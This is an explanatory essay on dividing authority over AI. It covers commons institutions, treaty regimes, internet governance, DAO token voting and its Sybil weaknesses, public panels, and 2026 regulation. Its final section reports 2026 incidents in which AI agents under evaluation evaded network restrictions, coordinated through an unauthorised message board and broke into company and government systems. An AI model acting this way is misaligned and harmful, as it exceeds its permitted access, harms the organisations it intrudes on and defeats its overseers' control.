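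Later research has qualified these conclusions. Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined combinations of principles in 69 cases. Rules that suit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions mattered for irrigation, fisheries and forests, while the importance of the other principles varied among the three. A systematic review by Baldwin, McGinnis and Kellner found that polycentric governance was associated with both good and bad outcomes.

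Most of this work compares communities with each other, not with governments or private owners. Some studies do compare them directly. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world as evidence against the presumption that governments always do a better job than users. Rejecting that presumption doesn't establish how often users do better.

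### Central and fragmented international regimes

The irrigators of Valencia have a state above them that can settle disputes they cannot settle themselves. Countries have no equivalent, so the history of treaties is a closer comparison for international AI governance. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on that history to weigh a single global AI body against many separate ones, discussing six considerations. World trade, for example, is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

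A central body has the advantage of political power. The WTO made equal treatment of all members a basic rule of world trade. Its influence also extends beyond trade, since negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. No environmental body has comparable authority. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the replacement of ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are also potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to correct the mistake. The WTO's influence can be harmful, though, if it discourages worthwhile environmental measures.

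Efficiency and ease of participation are also reasons to centralise. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings and reporting requirements, and a poor country has to find staff and travel money for all of them. In AI governance, each organisation must hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and campaign groups struggle to attend meetings scattered around the world.

A central body has the disadvantages that countries can be slow to agree on rules and that the institution can be difficult to change once it exists. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% tariff cut among 125 parties, though it covered much more than tariffs. The International Labour Organization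 found change difficult when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s.

A central body can also be easier to capture. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having many institutions is only a partial defence, because only powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation can make a central body less rigid.

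Another problem for a central body is the trade-off between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement wanted the United States to join without a vote in the Senate, so they settled for national pledges and reviews with few legal obligations. The United States joined and later left. Smaller agreements may attract countries that would reject a comprehensive one. For example, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership secured non-binding climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

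Forum shopping, or choosing the institution most likely to give the desired result, can help or hurt. Rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body. They moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines, frustrated with slow negotiations, helped create a separate treaty that banned the weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

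Neither central nor separate institutions are clearly better at coordinating policy. A central body can keep its own rules consistent. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one and may even merge, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many regional and bilateral agreements eventually did to form the WTO. That took decades, and for many years countries picked whichever forum suited them or did nothing.

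Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would be hard to replace. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether the existing institutions contradict each other, work together and fill the gaps between them.

Their cases show how each consideration can work, but they picked the cases to illustrate the considerations and did not count how often each outcome occurs. The contrast between trade and the environment has another possible explanation. The United States backed the main trade and financial institutions, so the power of those institutions may mostly reflect American power. In security, the countries with a technological lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. A global AI body that the leading AI countries did not want would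 probably be weak whatever its structure.

### Internet governance

The internet grew into a global system without a single governing body. When someone opens a website, their computer looks up the site's name to find a numerical address, then exchanges data with that address in a format both sides understand. Separate organisations are responsible for the formats, addresses and names. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops the technical standards that allow networks to work together. Regional registries each coordinate the numerical addresses in their part of the world. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates names and other identifiers that must be unique worldwide.

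No single body runs the internet, as Komaitis (2026) points out in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. This arrangement has two advantages. The tasks are fairly easy to separate, since a registry can hand out addresses without setting standards. The standards also need little enforcement, because a network that ignores them has trouble exchanging data with others.

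Internet security institutions developed largely in response to the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself from computer to computer and disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988. The people trying to stop it had no organised way to work together. A coordination centre called CERT was set up afterwards, but companies, universities and governments also formed their own incident-response teams, close to the networks they protected, and CERT did not become a world authority on computer security. In 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams began to link these teams so that they could exchange information across borders.

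Komaitis wants AI governance to follow the same principle. He was responding to a September 2026 call initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister and signed by leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries. The leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and for work on a new international institution, which could set standards and convene governments when models reach dangerous capabilities. Komaitis considers the testing essential but has doubts about the institution. Few public bodies can test a frontier model themselves, so governments depend on the companies they regulate for evidence, and a new global body would not by itself change that.

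He would build up and connect many national and regional testing institutes. A researcher in Nairobi might notice failures in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would need common methods, so that results from London and Nairobi could be compared, and secure ways to share sensitive findings. They would also need access to frontier models, and accreditation to show that they could handle them safely.

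Komaitis adds that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and that he wants to apply the principle behind the internet's institutions, not recreate them. The concentration matters a good deal, because each team could repair its own network after a worm, whereas an institute that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model has to ask the developer to fix it and may need the developer's permission even to run the test. Safety standards also lack the self-enforcement of internet standards, since a model released without any safety tests would still work and might reach customers sooner.

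Internet governance is therefore a good precedent for spreading expertise and sharing incident reports, but a poor one for deciding whether a developer may release a model, because none of these bodies' main tasks involves that kind of veto.

### Climate action without waiting for a treaty

Late in her career, Elinor Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change. She argued, as the Cosmos Institute recounts, that cities, regions, countries and groups of countries should cut emissions in parallel. They would try different methods and learn from the results, and voters could see whether their own governments kept their promises. Many people believed that only an enforceable global treaty could work and that anything less was a distraction, but Ostrom argued that waiting for everyone to agree was risky because emissions would continue in the meantime.

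Total emissions are a poor test of this argument. Global carbon dioxide emissions are higher than when countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in the 1990s, so the mixture of treaties and separate efforts has not solved the problem. But nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the separate efforts, or under a strict treaty. The effects of the two approaches are also hard to separate, because both were in use at the same time and governments may have adopted local policies in response to a treaty.

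Local figures can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a city introduces a carbon charge and its emissions fall by 20%. If half of that fall came from a steelworks moving to the next region and a quarter from a recession, the charge reduced global emissions by only a quarter of the reported amount. A better test would compare similar places with and without such a policy, before and after it began, and count any emissions that moved elsewhere.

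Even strong evidence from climate policy would apply only partly to AI. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a city avoids emitting slightly reduces warming, so a group covering half of the world's emissions can still do a lot of good. But one developer's release of a dangerous model can undo everyone else's restraint, as in the unilateralist's curse. Polycentric action works better when separate contributions add up, as they do in safety research, repairing vulnerable software and training evaluators. This is much less true of withholding model weights.

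### Which of these features frontier AI has

The systems that lasted had members who needed each other. A farmer who steals water one week needs the others to respect his or her turn the next, and cannot move the land to another river. Frontier developers are far fewer than Valencia's farmers and easy to identify, which should make agreements simpler to negotiate. But a developer that has published a model's weights no longer needs the others' cooperation to keep the model in use. Chips are the closest equivalent to irrigation water, because every developer needs a continuing supply and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

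In the older institutions, monitoring took little effort, and the monitors answered to people who would suffer if they did the job badly. Frontier AI mostly lacks these conditions. Developers cannot watch a rival's training run the way farmers can watch a neighbour's field, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access. Data centres are easier to observe than the work done inside them.

In older layered institutions, mistakes were usually small enough to correct. Someone who flooded a neighbour's field could pay for the damage, and a modest fine was enough because a repeat offender could be fined more. A faulty chatbot is similar because its provider can withdraw it, but a developer cannot withdraw model weights once they are published.

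The higher levels of governance in Valencia cover nearly everyone who shares the river, whereas no body covers all the countries where a released model could do harm. People harmed by such a model are therefore in a weaker position than the farmer with the flooded field, who can take the offender to the tribunal the following Thursday.

Finally, these institutions had time to learn. Valencia's irrigators revised their rules over centuries, often after serious conflicts, and the internet's security teams took two years after the Morris worm to form their first international forum. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so an AI institution that took two years to respond to its first serious incident would by then face several newer generations of models.

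## Trials inside AI: token voting and public panels

Attempts to share authority over AI are only a few years old, and the best documented ones use either token votes or public panels. In a token vote, people who hold a digital token decide on a proposal, and their votes usually count in proportion to the number of tokens they own. In a public panel, a company or government asks a group of ordinary people to judge, for example, what a chatbot should refuse to do.

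Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) typically use token voting. Their members vote on decisions that software on a blockchain records or carries out. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner controls. Many of the DAOs that researchers have measured run financial services, so the results are better evidence about token voting than about AI.

### How a token vote works

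A DAO issues tokens that people can usually buy and sell, and the most common voting rule is one vote per token, according to *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of DAO research by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025). Suppose a DAO manages a pool of AI chips and has issued 1,000 tokens. Ana holds 400 of them, and 600 other people hold one each. If 60 of the small holders vote against her, Ana wins by 400 to 60. To defeat her, more than two-thirds of the small holders would have to vote against her. In a data cooperative with one vote per member, she would have one vote out of 601.

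Few people want to study every proposal, so most DAOs let holders lend their votes to a delegate. Holders keep their tokens and can take the votes back at any time. If 200 of the small holders delegated to Ben, he would cast 201 votes including his own and could seriously challenge Ana. But the small holders could also delegate to Ana, who would then control the pool outright.

A proposal usually starts in an online forum. Someone who holds or represents enough tokens then submits it formally, and voting lasts several days. It passes if it wins a majority and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes. In many DAOs, anyone can then inspect the approved change during a waiting period before the software carries it out. A small committee may also be able to pause or cancel changes in an emergency.

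Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) that a DAO can be open at one of these steps and closed at another. For instance, anyone might be able to post in the forum, while only a handful of people have enough tokens to submit a proposal.

### Turnout and concentration

Madhwal and colleagues found that in the median of 54 DAOs, the votes cast on recent proposals amounted to 4.3% of all tokens. Balietti and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 6.3% for average participation in DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. Participation is also low when measured by members instead of tokens. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) reports that in the median DAO only 4.16% of members had voted or made a proposal, though smaller DAOs tended to have higher rates.

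DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer were exceptions, with average participation of about 64%, according to *Democracy for DAOs* (2025). But that figure measures voting power, so most members may not have voted. In the chip pool, Ana could produce a turnout of 40% by herself.

Several researchers have measured how concentrated the votes are. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, traced the token holders of four financial DAOs in 2022 and 2023.

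| Source | Number of DAOs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Madhwal and colleagues | 52 | In the median DAO, the largest delegate has 42% of delegated votes and the ten largest have 98% |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 | In 39 DAOs, the top ten hold more than half the voting power |
| Born and colleagues | 4 | The top 100 holders have over 80% of the tokens |
| An earlier analysis that Balietti and colleagues cite | 342 | Voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal control 76.2% of voting power |

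Some large holders are exchanges that keep tokens for thousands of customers, so ownership may be less concentrated than it looks. That caveat does not apply to delegates, who can vote as they like. In the median DAO, two delegates together have a majority of the delegated votes.

Quorums often fail to prevent a tiny group from deciding for everyone. Madhwal and colleagues identified a reachable quorum in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of these the largest delegate could meet it alone, though that delegate could still lose if enough others voted against. In 11 more DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total of all delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated.

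### Safeguards that concentrate power

Apathy is only one cause of low turnout. Pahari and colleagues found that three common features of DAOs, each introduced for a sensible reason, tend to concentrate votes.

The first is registration, which 36 of the 48 DAOs require before a holder can vote. It helps exclude tokens that should not count, such as those in the DAO's own treasury. But on average only 21% of eligible tokens are registered. Many owners keep their tokens on an exchange or lend them out for interest, which usually prevents them from voting with those tokens.

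Another is staking, in which voters must lock up their tokens, sometimes for years. Without it, an attacker can buy tokens, vote to take the treasury's money, and then sell the tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten attackers had bought large numbers of tokens, and report that no DAO with staking had suffered this kind of attack.

But people dislike locking up their money, so intermediaries stake the tokens for them, pass on most of the profits and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes in Curve, a financial DAO, and another controls 65% of the votes in Balancer.

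The last is delegation. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates had a noticeably larger share of the votes than the ten largest voters would have had without delegation. The websites where holders choose a delegate may contribute to this. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that these sites let users sort delegates by how many votes or supporters they have, or at random, but offer little help in finding one who shares the user's views.

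Some of this can be fixed. Exchanges could pass voting rights on to their customers, as stockbrokers do with shares, and a DAO could let holders split their votes among several delegates. One of the 48 DAOs already allows such splitting, and it was the only one in which delegation made voting power less concentrated.

It would be harder to stop people from buying influence. In 2024 a large token holder known as Humpy bought up tokens in Compound, a lending DAO, and used them to pass a proposal that sent 30% of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled, according to Balietti and colleagues. If a DAO governed an AI model, a rival developer could buy votes on the model's safety rules in the same way. The other members might never find out who had bought the votes, since Born and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters they studied.

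### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of large token holders and give more weight to people who care strongly about an issue. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits.

| Votes on one question | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Suppose every member of a university computing pool gets 100 credits a year to spend on votes, and each extra vote on the same proposal costs more than the last. A biologist who strongly opposes one proposal can spend all 100 credits on ten votes against it. A colleague with milder views can cast five votes on each of four proposals. The rising price gives people a reason to spend heavily only on what matters most to them.

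In the version for DAOs, a wallet (an account on the blockchain) with *w* tokens has √*w* votes. A holder with 10,000 tokens therefore has 100 votes. One hundred people with 100 tokens each have ten votes each, or 1,000 in total, although together they also own 10,000 tokens.

This works only if each person has one wallet, but on most blockchains anybody can open as many as they like. If the large holder splits the 10,000 tokens evenly among 100 wallets, each wallet gets ten votes, for a total of 1,000. Voting under many false identities is called a Sybil attack.

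Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) show in *Concave is the New Linear* that fees do not make it too expensive to split tokens across wallets, though defenders of quadratic voting hoped they would. Suppose an attacker has *a* tokens, and opening a wallet and voting with it costs *c* tokens. With *n* wallets, each has *a*/*n* − *c* tokens left to vote with, so the attacker has *n*√(*a*/*n* − *c*) votes. The attacker gets the most votes, *a*/(2√*c*), by using *a*/(2*c*) wallets.

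An attacker with 10,000 tokens, facing a fee of one token per wallet, gets the most votes by opening 5,000 wallets. Fees use up half the tokens, and the rest yield 5,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single wallet. An attacker with twice as many tokens gets twice as many votes, so power is again proportional to wealth. The result is worse than ordinary token voting because honest people who keep their tokens in one wallet still get only the square root of their token count in votes.

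Bennett and colleagues prove that no rule based only on wallet balances can avoid the problem if the fee per wallet stays the same. They also recalculated the votes on 50 real proposals from five large DAOs as if they had used quadratic voting. Splitting tokens across wallets would have multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. On the exchange Uniswap, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a vote with $300 million at stake.

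The remedy is to verify voters' identities, or to require approval from a second chamber whose members are verified. Quadratic voting could therefore suit the university pool, whose members are already known. A worldwide DAO with anonymous members would have to give up some anonymity first.

### Who decides in decentralised AI projects

Bittensor is a large network in which people supply AI services in return for a cryptocurrency, TAO. Each of its subnets is devoted to a task, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold, and 128 were active in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). In every subnet, miners do the task and validators score their work. The network pays out new currency according to the scores. The miners get 41%, the validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%.

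The work is therefore widely distributed, but the power to change the network's rules is concentrated. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is currently no voting on the blockchain. Changes to the network's software go through a "triumvirate" of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation.

The network used to have more checks. The December 2024 edition of Bittensor's *Governance* described a system in which the triumvirate made proposals and a senate, formed from the delegates with the most support, had to approve them by majority. The network's developers have since removed the senate from the software.

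They plan a replacement, which Taostats' *Decentralized governance* described in June 2026. Twenty appointed community members would submit proposals, and two of the triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one within seven days. Up to 32 voters, drawn from the top 16 subnet owners and the top 16 validators, would then review each approved proposal. Ordinary token holders would not vote directly.

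The system was not yet in use in August 2026, according to Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*. Even after launch, the review would not constrain the triumvirate until the seats were filled.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, a major developer of subnets, left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders, of keeping control over the network. Covenant's founder alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to its subnets and used token sales to pressure it. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denies being able to suspend the payments. Whoever is right, the network had no elected or independent body to settle the dispute. Covenant could only leave, and TAO fell 15% before partly recovering.

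Other projects share authority without tokens. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025) describes EleutherAI, which began as volunteers on a chat server who reproduced advanced language models in public, with no formal membership or constitution. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts hundreds of thousands of models, sets the content rules itself but relies on users to help moderate and document what they share. The Reflexive Machine concludes that such arrangements can complement state regulation or even substitute for it.

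The first half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. Volunteers who dislike EleutherAI's norms can do their research elsewhere, and developers Hugging Face turns away can publish on another site. Both projects govern people who want to take part, while a regulator also has to deal with people who don't.

### Whether decentralised AI is safer

Supporters of decentralised AI think it is safer because no single company or government can misuse it. Balietti and colleagues describe advantages of blockchain systems that would carry over to decentralised AI. Outsiders can check how members voted and where the money went. The network keeps working when many of its computers fail, and it is hard to censor. Open research like EleutherAI's also lets many people look for errors that a company's staff might miss.

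Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, accept that decentralisation reduces some of the risks of central control. But they argue that it can leave nobody able to stop a harmful system. Existing laws assume that a regulator can find the developer or operator and order it to fix the problem. With a decentralised system, there may be nobody to find, which Hu and Rong call the accountability gap. Even if the regulator finds the person responsible, that person may no longer be able to change or switch off the system (the incapacitation gap).

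Their example, from outside AI, is Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments. A court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison, but the software continued to run on its blockchain.

Supporters and critics are partly describing the same property, since if a dictator cannot shut a system down, a court cannot do so either, even after the system has harmed people. Bittensor's three keys are a failure of decentralisation, but they may also be a safeguard, because an authority that wanted to change the network's rules would know whom to approach.

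Hu and Rong suggest building limits into the technology in advance, so that some actions are impossible whoever is in charge. They add that such limits need democratic authorisation and ways for people to contest them. The question of who decides then arises earlier, when the designers choose the limits. Both sides argue from how the systems work and don't compare how much harm centralised and decentralised systems have done.

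### How a public panel works

Public panels avoid false identities because the organisers know who the participants are. Each panel has a remit, which sets out the question, and a population whose views it should represent. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) write in *Democratic AI is Possible* that panel members are usually chosen by lot.

A simple draw among volunteers would give a distorted sample, since people who accept an invitation to discuss AI differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 60% of a country's adults have no university degree, but only 120 of 400 volunteers have none. To fill 100 places, the organisers could draw 60 people from those 120 and 40 from the 280 graduates, so that the panel matches the country on education. They can do the same for age, sex and region, but they cannot fully correct for an interest in technology, which probably influenced who volunteered.

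Members then learn about the question from experts and from people it affects, and discuss it in small groups. An independent organisation often runs the process so that the company with a stake in the answer does not choose the speakers. A panel costs far more per person than a survey, but it records what people think after they have heard the arguments.

A panel may write recommendations together and vote on them at the end. A larger group can instead work online, where each participant proposes short statements and votes on other people's. The online format is cheaper and includes more people, but participants may have less chance to change each other's minds.

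Majorities can also overlook small groups. If 1,000 people rank possible rules for a chatbot and 20 of them speak a minority language, a rule against insults in that language will probably come near the bottom, however much those 20 need it. Cohen and Suzor (2024) similarly argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, may not get majority attention if it mainly affects a marginalised group.

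### What the companies tried

Anthropic ran the trial that came closest to changing a model. It trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for them to follow. In 2023, for its Collective Constitutional AI project, the company recruited a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Its staff removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on the resulting list. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company later used one of these principles to train a model it released.

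Even light editing involves some discretion. Suppose participants approve one statement that a chatbot should always be honest and another that it should be gentle with people in distress. An editor who merges them has to decide which takes priority when a frightened patient asks about a poor prognosis, even though participants didn't vote on that.

Meta held Community Forums, in which panels meant to be representative discussed questions about AI. Their conclusions informed the company's policies and products, but Meta did not have to follow them.

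OpenAI took a more indirect approach. In 2023 it launched "democratic inputs to AI", a grant programme for research into methods the public could use to set rules for AI systems. OpenAI was testing procedures more than asking the public to judge a particular model.

Cohen and Suzor doubt that such trials disperse much power, because the company decides which questions to ask and which answers are feasible. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that commercial laboratories tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom early on, when they decide what to build. A company can also leave out the questions that most threaten its business, so a panel might debate how a chatbot should discuss elections without being asked whether the company should release the chatbot.

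They also object that discussion aimed at consensus can hide disagreement. Confident speakers may dominate, and silence may be mistaken for agreement. The public that a general-purpose model affects also keeps changing as people find new uses for it, so a panel that was representative at first may not stay so.

Cohen and Suzor propose adding ways for the public to challenge decisions from outside. Affected people need to be able to organise, different bodies should make and review decisions, and critics need information that does not come from the company. A disability organisation could then demand a review of a harmful rule without waiting to be invited to a panel.

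### Did the public advise or decide?

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much authority an organisation has handed over, much as the levels for self-driving cars describe how much of the driving has passed from the human to the machine. The table applies the framework to rules on when an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Effect on the persuasion rules |
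|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Advises | The company interprets the panel's recommendations as it sees fit |
| 2 | Drafts the decision | The panel's text applies unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Decides | The company must adopt the text if it is legal and technically possible |
| 4 | Decides, and starts automatically | A set event, such as a planned release, triggers a binding panel |
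| 5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when and how panels take place |

The framework rates both Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at level 1, though two of its authors worked at Meta. Anthropic's trial would have reached level 2 if the company had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting principles beforehand, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. By the same definitions, OpenAI's grants alone did not take the company beyond level 0, because paying for research into voting methods gives nobody a say over a model.

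Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts, has more authority. Its rulings on individual posts are binding and routine, so Ovadya and colleagues put them at level 4, but its opinions on wider policy are advisory. The board is not meant to represent the public, however, and Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately from power. A binding decision by an unrepresentative or badly informed group could be worse than good advice.

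DAOs have the opposite weakness to the company panels. Their votes are often binding, and members can even change the voting rules, which would otherwise suggest level 5. But the framework counts a process as democratic only if its participants are in some sense equal, and they aren't when Ana has 400 votes. Bittensor's token holders currently have no vote at all.

Not every decision needs a high level. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. All three conditions apply to releasing a dangerous model's weights, but none applies to a chatbot's choice of greeting, which users can change themselves.

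They expect companies to object that panels are slow, and reply that better methods can make panels faster and that companies can still act more quickly than legislatures. This reply is reasonable for a rule that lasts a year. It is less convincing for a release decision a developer wants to make within weeks, unless the panel has already agreed on the conditions for release and leaves experts to check whether the model meets them.

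### Which functions have worked

DAOs have shown that software can record votes, hold money and carry out decisions without a central office. In 2021 ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution. After it lost the auction, the software let contributors reclaim their money. But its members had agreed on one simple goal. In DAOs that make many contested decisions, the software still counts votes well, but most members do not vote and a few delegates could often outvote the rest.

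Public panels have shown that ordinary people can write principles a company can use in training. The Oversight Board is evidence that a company can also accept binding rulings on individual decisions. Handing over those decisions is fairly safe because removing a post by mistake is easy to reverse, unlike releasing model weights.

None of these trials let the public veto a training run or the release of a frontier model. None let a representative panel divide scarce compute among competing users or penalise a developer that broke its promises. They also did not test what happens when two levels of authority disagree about a model, because Bittensor's planned review had not begun.

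A company that wanted to go further could start with a reversible decision. It could promise to adopt a panel's rules on political persuasion for one year, publish in advance the grounds on which it might veto a rule, and let an outside organisation check whether the model follows the rules. If the rules worked badly, the company could retrain the model and the panel could meet again.

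## How authority over AI is divided in late 2026

Public panels and token votes still decide very little about frontier models. Companies, legislatures, regulators and diplomats have made the rules for developers piece by piece, with no overall design. A series of incidents tested this polycentric system in 2026.

The best documented of these incidents began in May, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got around network restrictions. By July they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), diplomats were by then working on AI at three scales: coalitions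 of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China, and the UN's processes for all countries. National and state laws, outside evaluators and the developers themselves operate below the international level.

### Developers and the evaluators inside them

Unless a government intervenes, a developer decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. It can also shut down any model that runs on its own servers, but it has no power over its competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their most capable models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company pausing alone would risk falling behind without making the world any safer.

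Competitors can still learn from each other's disclosures. After OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

Amodei and Altman also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and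 ask them to delay publication.

Outsiders sometimes find what a company's staff have missed. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that researchers at Transluce discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The discovery came before OpenAI announced its agreement with Transluce, so closer access might reveal considerably more.

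Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor whose decisions it dislikes. The supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everybody knows beforehand, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger the day before a release can warn the company and later publish a report, but cannot delay the release.

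The power to stop something is not enough if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns about the bank for years. But it never took the strongest step available, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

METR's presence in both companies lets its staff notice when one takes a precaution that the other neglects. But if METR's methods miss a kind of danger, both companies may miss it too, like the developers in the earlier example who shared a safety test.

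### The American states and Washington

California passed the first of the three state laws on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it cannot forbid a release.

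The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a foreign government's website and hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. Its framework for testing frontier models lets companies submit a model up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Only a select group of companies would know the framework's details, Forlini reported (2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). State regulators and foreign testing institutes therefore cannot tell whether a model that went through the federal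 tests has met their own requirements.

On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its official name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. According to Görgen, the text also encourages each company to name a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions.

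Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can penalise a company that ignores them. A board committee has some power, since a board can dismiss executives. But it also answers to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late.

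OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for launch by early 2027. It would, among other things, define how developers report incidents. Görgen writes that it was still unclear whether the White House accord would absorb this body or exist alongside it.

The government's compulsory powers go well beyond these schemes. In June it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable them for every customer. A developer deciding whether to join voluntary testing presumably remembers this. Courts can also compel developers, and a legal advocacy organisation has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face intrusion. A court can award damages even where no regulator has set rules, though usually only after the harm has occurred.

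### The European Union

The EU has much stronger formal powers than California. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

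They apply to the European market. A developer could comply by withdrawing a model from Europe while selling it everywhere else, and people abroad could still use it to attack Europeans. A recall would also achieve little once a model's weights were public.

### International bodies and declarations

International bodies have the most members but the least power to compel anyone. The table covers the main 2026 initiatives on frontier AI or on AI governance in general.

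| Initiative | Members or participants | Binding force | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July | Delegations from 163 countries | None; the co-chairs publish a summary | The UN General Assembly created it |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | More than 30 countries by Komaitis's count | None | Asks UN members to consider a new institution |
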